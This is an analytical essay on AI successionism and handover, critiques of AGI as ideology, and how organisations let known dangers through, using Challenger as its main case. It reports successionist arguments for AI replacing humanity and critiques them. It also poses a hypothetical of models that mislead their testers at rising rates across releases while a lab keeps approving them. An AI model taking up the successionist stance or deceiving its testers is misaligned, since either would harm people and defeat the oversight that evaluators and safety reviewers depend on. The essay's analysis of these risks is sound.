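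### The case for a successor

Successionists also have sincere arguments, and explaining why people like a conclusion doesn't refute it. One of the best-known advocates is Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised a symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports his argument that consciousness, and the moral value that comes with it, may be extremely rare and worth more than anything else. Humans keep it going for now, but AI might spread it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. Faggella suggests that, if so, people should let it, even if they go extinct as a result.

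The argument fails if the AIs aren't conscious, because replacing humanity with them would then destroy what Faggella wants to preserve. It also needs a reason to replace people instead of adding to them. If AI could fill a galaxy with happy minds, leaving Earth to humans would sacrifice almost nothing by comparison. Kulveit also questions whether succession would be legitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so it would probably require force or trickery. He thinks a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over, and that this might be desirable. But he doesn't think this shows that the kind of succession people are likely to get would be good, or that they should let it happen now. A commenter thought this still conceded too much, because most people wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle away even if humanity had reached its full potential.

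Another argument came from a commenter who doesn't work in AI and so, by their own account, lacks the temptations Kulveit describes. The commenter argued that if there are many ways to destroy civilisation, people will eventually find one with or without AI. A powerful AI could protect itself, so building it might leave some intelligence in the solar system instead of none. This argument is strong if humanity is almost certain to destroy itself without AI. But if the chance is 20%, refusing to build such an AI leaves people alive in four cases out of five, with more time to make it safe.

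### How common is successionism?

Outright successionists appear to be a small minority, though some of them are influential. Sun considers such views uncommon in the labs but encountered them in a few conversations with prominent people. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI. Another was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year.

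Vox, by contrast, says successionism is not a fringe view. Its reporter attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, whose guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told her he was "okay with" humans not surviving, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. But attending doesn't imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former congressman, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told Carson it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

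Many later reports add little independent evidence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that ideas favouring succession have gradually gained momentum, but cites only the Vox report. Shapiro (2026), who used to support succession, describes its supporters as a "growing, but still small, chorus" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a program whose only job is to start another one). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took him to mean that AI should replace humanity, but he didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

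*AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) defines "handoverism" as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI. People could survive a handover, and even live well under it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says Teslo thinks the share is higher in AI companies. This is one person's estimate, not a survey result. Amodei publicly rejected the idea in late November, but Williams doubts his sincerity.

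Definitions change the count in another way. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the usual label leaves out people who want "posthumans" to replace our species but want to become those posthumans themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Torres regards this as support for human extinction too, though many of these people would presumably say they were trying to survive.

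A useful survey would have to ask separately about replacement, handover and uploading, and about both what people want and what they expect. A man who builds AI at one of the big labs told Teslo (2026), for *Handing over humanity*, that he saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. Someone counting handoverists might include him, but he said this wasn't his preferred outcome, just much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

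## Is the pursuit of AGI an ideology?

Many critics outside the AI safety community see that man's hope for a benevolent AI and his fear of extinction as parts of the same ideology. They argue that belief in AGI lets a few companies claim money, land, data and political attention that they couldn't otherwise justify. On this view, warnings of catastrophe help the companies too, because they imply that the technology is very powerful. But insiders such as Jacob Coxon think the danger is real and object to the labs running that risk. "The Possessed Machines", whose anonymous author makes an unverified claim to have worked at a lab, takes the same position.

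### TESCREAL

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of beliefs. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance people, for example to let them live indefinitely), extropianism (settling space and becoming many new kinds of mind), singularitarianism (expecting a superhuman intelligence before long), cosmism (much like extropianism, but with older roots in Russia), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these beliefs have common origins, attract many of the same people and drive the race to build AGI.

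The most contested part of their argument concerns eugenics. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* mentions that they coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics. Eugenics began in the nineteenth century with Francis Galton. Its followers hoped to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having any. Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and a movement took the name in the late 1980s. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm for this a second wave of eugenics.

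*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's evidence, which comes from the writings of prominent figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. It includes offensive remarks by well-known members of these communities, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence many critics consider racist. Gebru and Torres also point to tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires. They acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do.

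The paper also makes an engineering argument that has nothing to do with Galton. Engineers test a product for its intended use, such as a bridge carrying its maximum load or a drug treating a disease at a given dose. Nobody can write a complete test for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres consider such a system inherently unsafe. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems." One could answer that computers are general-purpose too, and regulators handle this by approving particular uses, such as the software in a pacemaker. But that works only if someone checks each use, and a chatbot's users find new ones every day.

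Torres has since stated the causal claim more strongly, writing in *TESCREAL*, an entry in an Oxford reference work, that the race emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission" of realising utopia. This is plausible for the early years, when believers such as Luke Nosek backed DeepMind, but less so now that the industry raises money from the general public. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that SpaceX based much of its pitch to investors on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close. People could buy its shares in June 2026 because they expected a profit, without believing in a cosmic mission.

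### A family quarrel

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan objects that the label joins people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan does see some use for the label. An outsider might notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect a very strange future, and soon, just as a medieval peasant hearing about American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and the rule of law. But Brennan thinks Torres goes further and treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

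Torres told Religion News Service (2026) that such disputes are like family disputes, which can be vicious even though the relatives "share most everything else". That may be true, but it weakens the explanation. If the same beliefs lead Yudkowsky to demand an end to AGI research and Andreessen to demand more of it, then something else must explain why companies are building it, perhaps money, rivalry, or a different estimate of the danger. Brennan thinks that Torres and the longtermists also disagree mainly about the factual question of how likely AI is to drive humanity extinct in the next few decades.

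Torres also worries that people who weigh trillions of future lives against the 8 billion now alive could justify almost anything. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting that way. Many rationalists and effective altruists consciously stop short of their wildest conclusions, which they call "getting off the crazy train", but the Zizians did not. Brennan admits that those who stop find it hard to give a principled reason for stopping where they do.

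The eugenics argument relies heavily on association. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, statistical ideas that researchers now use to measure racial bias in software. Rejecting AGI because of Huxley would be a genetic fallacy, like rejecting regression because of Galton. A charge of prejudice today needs current evidence, and remarks by a few prominent people don't show what thousands of others think. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the whole account "highly polemical" and complained that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

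Data on whose problems the field works on would be better evidence. In Silva's collection of conference papers, safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 (from roughly 35 a year to 1,300) and overtook ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and about 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because Silva had the language models put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics. A paper about a racist chatbot would therefore rarely have counted as safety, even if its authors called it safety research.

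The labs' own rules are harder to explain away. Silva reports that the leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that most set none for discrimination (NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions). A defender could say that these frameworks exist for sudden disasters and other policies and laws deal with discrimination. But the choice fits what some leading figures have said. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

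### Hao's empire

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) focuses more on the resources AI companies take than on their founders' reading. According to the climate publication Drilled, Hao considers AI a colonial project in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his allies seek imperial power. Like older empires, theirs depends on extracting labour, energy, minerals, land and water.

Hao compares the AGI industry to an empire, with AGI as its creed. OpenAI says it is building AGI for the benefit of all humanity, much as European colonisers said they were bringing civilisation. Next to that promise, the water a data centre uses or the low wages of people who label training data can seem minor. Hao interviewed many current and former OpenAI employees and reported from places that supply the industry, including Kenya and Chile. She wants communities to contest these projects and developers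 to build smaller systems for particular tasks.

One figure in that reporting was badly wrong. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, could need more than a thousand times the water the town's entire population consumed. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., questioned the number. In her first reply, Hao attributed most of his criticisms to philosophical differences, but she also gave him her source. It was a document from the municipal water agency that listed the town's 2019 consumption as 5,097,946 litres. Cerrillos has about 88,000 people, so that would have been 58 litres each for the year, or less than a glass of water a day.

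The document had litres where it should have had cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. Hao (2025) confirmed the error with her Chilean collaborator, published a correction and thanked Masley. With the right units, her estimate of the data centre's water use falls from a thousand times the town's to roughly the same amount. Masley thinks this is still too high and puts the data centre's use at about 0.22 times the town's, or 3% of the municipal system that supplies it. Undark (2025) reports that he had spent months questioning commonly quoted figures on AI and water.

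The correction removes one of the book's most striking examples of extraction and is a reason to check the other numbers. It doesn't affect Hao's reporting on OpenAI's staff or on the people who label data. Even an accurate water figure would not have shown that the company is an empire, since a brewery also uses a lot of water. The comparison with empire depends on whether the people harmed had any say, and on whether the promise of AGI persuaded officials to accept terms they would have refused from a brewery.

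### AI Now on an argument that ends all others

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more concerned with how talk of AGI affects other debates. It wrote in 2025 that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate, saying that people aren't set up to coordinate a solution to climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the world needs more data centres, because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Unlike earlier promoters of technical fixes, someone who promises AGI doesn't have to explain how the fix would work, because the AGI is supposed to figure that out.

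AI Now thinks this also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. Both know things about wards and classrooms that engineers don't. But once people believe AGI is about to transform all work, nurses and parents are treated as people the change happens to, while engineers are treated as authorities on medicine and education. Governments also get an excuse to do nothing about present systems, because the race seems to continue whatever they do. AI Now wants the public to ask who benefits from the focus on AGI, and the people affected to help decide whether and how AI is used.

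Its historical precedent is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards, and AI Now points out that it too relied on scaling up computing power and data. But scaling later succeeded, with far more computing power and different methods, and produced the models that AI Now is criticising. The precedent shows that governments can waste money on AI out of fear of a rival, but it is weak evidence about whether the technology will work.

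AI Now counts warnings of extinction as part of the same myth. It argues that they make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage the idea of an arms race with China, and attract customers to the products they warn about. It also argues that they reduce the political debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. AI Now doesn't measure any of these effects, and one of its examples, American export controls, fits its argument poorly. The controls cost American chip companies sales, although they may also protect American labs from Chinese competitors.

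### Conspiracy theory and religion

In an October 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that people keep believing in it because the idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, its believers feel they have seen a truth other people miss, and it offers a kind of salvation. If he is right, the public should stop planning around the dates AI companies predict for AGI and judge AI by what it already does.

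The comparison works best for the dates, which companies can move without giving up the belief. It works less well for the sense of having seen something early, because conspiracy theorists don't usually turn out to be right. Rationalists had that feeling about covid in early 2020, and they were right. People who believed in scaling also correctly predicted that larger models would keep getting more capable, which anyone could check.

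The comparison with religion is older and comes in several versions. Gebru and Torres point to eschatology, the part of theology about the end of the world. People in the movements they describe believe AGI will bring either paradise or doom, depending on whether its makers get it right. Sammons (2026) took up the idea in a Catholic magazine, in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, and called the movement an "ape of Catholicism". Sammons presumably objects more to its being false than to its being a religion. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that if this is enough to make a religion, then "I'm all for religion".

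Predicting either disaster or a better world is also weak evidence of faith. Climate scientists warn of catastrophe and recommend a way to avoid it, and they base their forecasts on measurements. Critics who use the comparison with religion to discredit belief in AGI have to show that believers hold it regardless of the evidence.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a worldview in which technology is unstoppable and solves problems better than anything else, a confidence that sometimes becomes a quasi-religious faith. In its account, longtermism's concern for the far future can motivate people either to build AGI or to criticise those who do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) examines how people use an uncertain future to justify sacrifices in the present. Its clearest example is Andreessen, who wrote that preventable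 deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder". He is accusing people who want regulation now of causing deaths that are speculative.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the heads of rival labs published within weeks of each other in 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. Altman writes in confident declarations and Amodei hedges a great deal, but Barkett found the same four moves in both essays. Each man denies that he is a prophet but prophesies anyway. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history, admits to serious risks without becoming less optimistic, and presents his company as essential to the future without mentioning that it is a business.

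Barkett accepts that both men wrote partly to reassure investors and regulators, but thinks that such essays also create authority. If a chief executive speaks for humanity often enough, people start to treat him as entitled to do so, and they stop discussing alternatives such as slower development or public control. Barkett worries that outsiders have no institution through which to contest that authority.

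Barkett examined only two essays and didn't compare them with, say, one by the head of a drug company, so the four moves may be common among founders in any industry. The result is also awkward for Gebru and Torres. Barkett argues that the two men write alike because they occupy the same position, despite their firms' different cultures and attitudes to risk. If so, a successor who had never heard of transhumanism might write much the same essay.

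### Vague, profitable or false?

Critics of AGI often combine three claims: that the term is ill defined, that belief in AGI serves the people who profit from it, and that AGI will not arrive. Each could be true without the others, and AI progress in 2026 has affected their plausibility very differently.

The complaint that AGI is poorly defined still holds. Tech Policy Press argued that the definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people offering them. Mark Zuckerberg has said he doesn't have a "one-sentence, pithy definition". A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. By that standard, a sufficiently profitable advertising system would be AGI, while a machine that cured every disease and gave the cures away would not. Better models make the problem more pressing, because people who agree about everything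 a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. But a vague word can still refer to something real, as "adult" does even though nobody can say exactly when a child becomes one.

The claim about profit also holds up. Companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and SpaceX, which made AGI a large part of its case to investors, had a market value of more than $2 trillion in September 2026. But profiting from a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. An oil company profits from the belief that there is oil under its land, whether or not there is any.

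The third claim has fared worst. AI Now relied on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, so researchers who doubted that route could still have expected AGI to arrive by another. AI Now also went much further than the survey, asserting that AI cannot create anything and can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already made. By the end of 2026, AI models could often complete programming work that takes a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. Even if AI only remixes existing work, it can therefore do original research in at least one field.

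None of this proves that AI will soon do the full range of intellectual work. Mathematics and programming are easier to train models on because a computer can check a proof or run a program. A critic can still reasonably doubt that progress will carry over to fields like diplomacy and teaching, but the general observation that models are shallow is no longer enough. The critic now needs to say where progress will stop and why.

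The critics' other arguments don't depend on the third claim. AI Now itself notes that AGI, if achieved, would further concentrate power in the handful of companies that control the data and computing, so someone who objects to that concentration should be more worried if AGI arrives than if it doesn't. Hao's complaints about labour and land would still apply if the technology worked. Critics who call AGI a myth have given readers a reason to dismiss these arguments each time a model does something impressive.

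### Is the fear part of the sales pitch?

Outside critics and insiders disagree most sharply about warnings of catastrophe. In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, Wallens (2026) argues that warnings from whistleblowers and chief executives alike conceal the industry's reactionary aims. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduces an interview with Gebru by asking whether the story of a godlike AI that will save or destroy humanity is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

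Coxon anticipated this when he resigned. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his statement that the fear is "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Some people still suspected a publicity stunt, which Solnit takes as a sign of how little the public trusts anyone in the industry.

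If the fear were mainly marketing, people should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reports the opposite, and so does Jasmine Sun, whose sources at the labs sounded optimistic once she started recording. Two people's reports don't settle the question, and some executives may exaggerate the danger while others hide it. But the reports are evidence against the idea that most of the fear is insincere.

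AI Now's version applies whether or not the speaker is sincere, since a frightened researcher and a cynical salesman can both persuade an investor that AI is enormously powerful. That makes it harder to refute, but also much less of an accusation, because anyone who honestly warns about a powerful technology has to say that it is powerful. If the technology really is dangerous, staying quiet to avoid advertising it would be a poor way to protect people.

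Warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and has said he thinks digital intelligence replacing people is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. AI Now cites him as someone whose fears have helped the industry, but that concerns the effect of his warnings, not his motive. Faith & Leadership's *Tuesday’s News & Ideas* (2026) lists coverage of an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV warned that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and undermine what it means to be human. His concerns are closer to AI Now's than to Hinton's.

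Torres is an even harder case for anyone who treats fear of catastrophe as a mark of the ideology. According to Brennan, Torres has written that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe will almost certainly happen at some point. That is at least as gloomy as much of what people at the labs say. Torres objects to what the labs' pessimists want after the danger has passed, which is often a posthuman future in space.

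The two kinds of critic would judge a reformed lab differently. If a lab's staff felt free to object, its leaders listened, and it delayed every release until outside testers were satisfied, much of the criticism in "The Possessed Machines" would no longer apply. Gebru and Torres would still object that the lab was trying to build a system nobody can properly test, and Hao would still ask whose water and labour it was using. Outside critics would also prefer to spend public money on reducing the harms AI already causes, while insiders who fear extinction would spend it on preventing a future disaster.

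They can still agree on what the labs should stop doing. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, whose rationalist movement is the R in TESCREAL, wants an indefinite pause.

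## How do organisations let known dangers through?

Organisations often let a known danger through in small steps, each of which looks reasonable to the people taking it. This could happen at an AI lab whatever its staff believe about AGI, so the explanation is useful both to critics who call AGI a myth and to those who fear it will kill everyone. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for more than eight years about the flaw that destroyed it.

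### How damaged seals became acceptable

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The second ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to reach either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, recommended a redesign. He then wrote two memos objecting to the joint, one of which warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The head of NASA's solid rocket motor branch signed both memos, but the Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol didn't think the gap would cause significant problems, and NASA kept the design.

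On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring, but the joint held. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, which left a margin of about 5%. NASA accepted damage that nobody had expected to see and decided to keep flying.

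In January 1985, after a launch at 53°F, the coldest so far, engineers found that gas had got past the first ring in several joints. Thiokol conceded that this was "not desirable" but called it acceptable. On a flight that April, one ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and its backup began to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, helped impose a "launch constraint", which should have held up flights until engineers had fixed the problem or shown why it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's.

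NASA officials kept reasoning that the damage was within their experience, and each safe flight added to that experience. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would still have had a 38% chance (0.96^24) of all ending safely.

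One of the safety checks made the damage more common. Before a launch, technicians pumped air into the joint to make sure the rings sealed. Putty in the joint could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the air pressure until it broke through the putty. During the flight, hot gas came through the same holes and burned the rings. Engineers had found one damaged ring in the joints between segments in the first nine flights. After NASA raised the pressure, more than half the flights had some damage there. Mulloy told the Commission that this had concerned him. But Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* points out that the shuttle kept returning, so the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to be working.

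### The night before the launch

The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by this advice but wouldn't launch against it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo the previous July that people could die if the seals failed. On the call, he explained that cold rubber sealed more slowly, but he couldn't put a number on the danger. Someone replied that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

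Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that no one was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol rejoined the call and supported the launch.

Lund said afterwards that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. When evidence is thin, whoever has to prove their case will usually lose, so a safety decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers, whose only evidence was a feeling, were in a similar position.

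The engineers were right to object, but the records of past flights contained better evidence for their case than anyone presented. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, and those flights showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

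### Did anyone have to break a rule?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she thought NASA's managers had broken safety rules to keep to their schedule. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that about halfway through a year with the Commission's evidence she realised she was wrong. The apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", and she thought the Commission had made the same mistake. A waiver, for instance, sounds like permission to ignore a danger, but Mulloy had described a regular procedure for checking whether the latest damage was still within the range of earlier tests and flights.

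Vaughan worked first from documents written before the accident, because she expected hindsight to distort people's memories, and interviewed NASA staff later. She concluded that engineers and managers had together built up a belief that the joints were an acceptable risk, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. People at NASA had got used to the burned rings one flight at a time, though an outsider who saw them in 1985 might have been horrified. Vaughan later joined the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

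Her reading doesn't clear NASA of every breach. According to the Commission, NASA's own rules required Mulloy's centre to tell the next level of management about the launch constraint, and it didn't. Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system mistakenly listed the problem as closed. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, said he had requested the closure "because I was asked to do it", although his team was still looking for a fix.

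The Commission thought it highly unlikely that top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. But it also found that an August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, and the shuttle kept flying. That supports Vaughan, since telling more senior people about a danger does little good if they also come to see it as normal.

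If she is right, an auditor who checks only whether an AI lab followed its safety policy could miss the problem. Suppose a model misleads its testers in 1% of trials, and the lab releases it with extra monitoring. Nothing bad happens. The lab then compares its next model with that one, and 2% looks like a small change. By the fifth model the figure could be 10%, even though the lab followed its policy in approving every release. To notice this, the auditor would have to compare the lab's limits from one year to the next.

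Engineers can fairly say that every new technology brings surprises, and that a programme that stopped for each one would never finish. Vaughan accepts this, since no test could reproduce all the forces of a shuttle flight and NASA's engineers had to learn by flying. Their response to a failed prediction is more revealing. The ring that lost 0.171 inches had disproved a calculation that it could lose at most 0.090. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the similar calculation for the other joints. NASA had instead blamed that ring's failure on a leak check at too low a pressure, and carried on. The explanation may have been correct, but accepting it meant that nobody had to ask what else they had misjudged.

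The analogy with AI has limits. NASA could usually recover the boosters and measure the burns, and a burned ring was plainly a milder form of the failure engineers feared. A model that misleads its testers leaves them less to inspect, and small deceptions in a test may or may not be precursors to a catastrophe. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes her method as comparing similar events in different settings, which refines a theory only if people also pay attention to the differences.

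### Rush, rewards and paperwork

Kroll and colleagues treat Challenger as one case of a broader hazard, poor risk perception. Organisations often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the chances that individual parts will fail. By this method, two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times should fail together once in 10,000. But if half the first safeguard's failures have causes that also defeat the second, they fail together once in 200. In the 1980s, overconfidence in the design of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, led operators and regulators to discount incidents, and several people died. A good benchmark score can give AI developers a similar false sense of control.

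Misaligned incentives can lead people to neglect a risk they could easily have found. Under business pressure, Boeing cut back safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX, arguing to regulators that the subsystem had already worked in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues see an equivalent in AI companies that reward staff for releases and growth while giving safety reviewers no power to block a launch.

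Constant rush also contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. Soviet leaders wanted nuclear plants built faster, and the industry ignored design flaws to keep up. Operators delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories would have enough power to meet their quotas. By the time the test began, on the night of the accident, the reactor was in a hazardous state that the late shift didn't recognise. In AI, talk of a race and the quick succession of models leave little time to understand one product before the next arrives. Companies also release test versions that other people soon depend on.

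Suppressed bad news is closest to what "The Possessed Machines" describes. The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by its depositors destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues add that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". They expect AI companies to sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers and publicists, which fits what former OpenAI employees told Transformer about the company's publication reviews.

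Compliance for show is harder to spot, because it resembles good practice. Many AI developers publish documents describing a model's data and tests. These can help reveal a danger if a team uses them to argue about whether the model is ready. But when someone fills them in afterwards to satisfy a requirement, they become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals", and a large number of irrelevant documents may even hide the risk.

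The list is better for finding problems than for measuring them. Almost any fast-growing company is in a hurry and rewards its staff for growth, but most don't cause disasters. Kroll and colleagues also give few documented cases from inside the frontier labs, so their AI examples are mostly warnings about what to look for.

### Why a whole meeting can stay silent

"The Possessed Machines" describes a safety meeting where nobody is willing to be the one who stops a risky deployment. The scene is lightly fictionalised, and the author's claim to have worked at a lab is unverified. According to the essay, an AI model also rewrote the original text to disguise the author's style, so the published wording isn't the author's own. The scene is weak evidence about any real lab, but a few ordinary assumptions are enough to produce a meeting like it.

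Suppose eight people are at the meeting, and each believes the release has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100, in whatever units they like. The expected loss is 5. A delay would remove the danger and cost only 2, so they should delay. But somebody has to propose it, and objecting has a social cost of 1, in annoyed colleagues and a reputation for being difficult. A person objects only if

chance of harm × size of loss × chance the objection works > social cost of objecting.

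If an objection has a 10% chance of working, the left side is 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is less than 1. All eight stay silent, and the lab accepts an expected loss of 5 to avoid a delay that would have cost 2. If the chance of success rises to 50%, the left side becomes 2.5 and speaking up is worth it. (Counting the cost of the delay against the objection lowers the two figures to 0.3 and 1.5, with the same result.)

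All eight care about the whole loss, including the part that falls on strangers. If they cared about only a tenth of it, even a 50% chance of success wouldn't make them speak, so the essay's "damaged" people would make matters worse.

Silence can also make a danger look smaller. If someone thinks the chance of harm is 5%, an objection with a 40% chance of preventing it would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. If that person sees that seven others look calm and lowers the estimate to 2%, the same objection would reduce the risk by only 0.8 points. The person then stays silent too, which can lead others to lower their own estimates.

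Challenger was different, because Boisjoly and Thompson did object repeatedly. Their objections had almost no chance of working once the managers had taken over the decision. A workshop on speaking up wouldn't have helped them. Kroll and colleagues conclude from the case that dissenters also need protected channels and a real ability to affect decisions.

A lab could try to provide this by letting anyone at the meeting stop a launch. An objection would then always work, but each person would still prefer that someone else object and take the social penalty. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose stopping the launch is worth 3 to each person (the 5 they avoid losing minus 2 for the delay), and whoever stops it loses 1. In the model's standard solution, each person stays silent just often enough that the others are indifferent between speaking and waiting. The chance that nobody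 speaks is 11% with two people in the room and 28% with eight. If the decision belongs to one named person, that person always stops the launch, because the gain of 3 outweighs the penalty of 1.

Appointing someone to argue against the launch is a weaker remedy than giving someone the power to decide whether it goes ahead. Experiments on teams have found that an appointed devil's advocate has limited effect when the dissent isn't sincere or the others regard it as a formality. The LessWrong suggestion to pay a team to make the strongest case for a halt has the same problem, unless the team can also impose a halt.

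Technology companies already bind themselves in this way to prevent outages. Under a practice called site reliability engineering, managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and a team that exceeds the limit can have its next launch delayed. Senior managers can usually overrule the delay, but doing so requires a formal review. Kroll and colleagues credit the practice's success to leaders who committed themselves before a particular launch was at stake. It also helps that outages quickly hurt the company itself. A lab may need more outside pressure to accept a similar limit on harms that fall mostly on other people.

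### Leaving, speaking out and staying

Doubters who lose the argument can resign, but they may lose shares and friends. Their past decisions can also make it harder to object, because someone who has approved three risky releases has to explain what makes the fourth different. Boisjoly had this difficulty on the night before the Challenger launch. One of the charts he used to argue against flying came from an earlier presentation explaining why it was safe to keep flying, and he had accepted that reasoning for normal temperatures.

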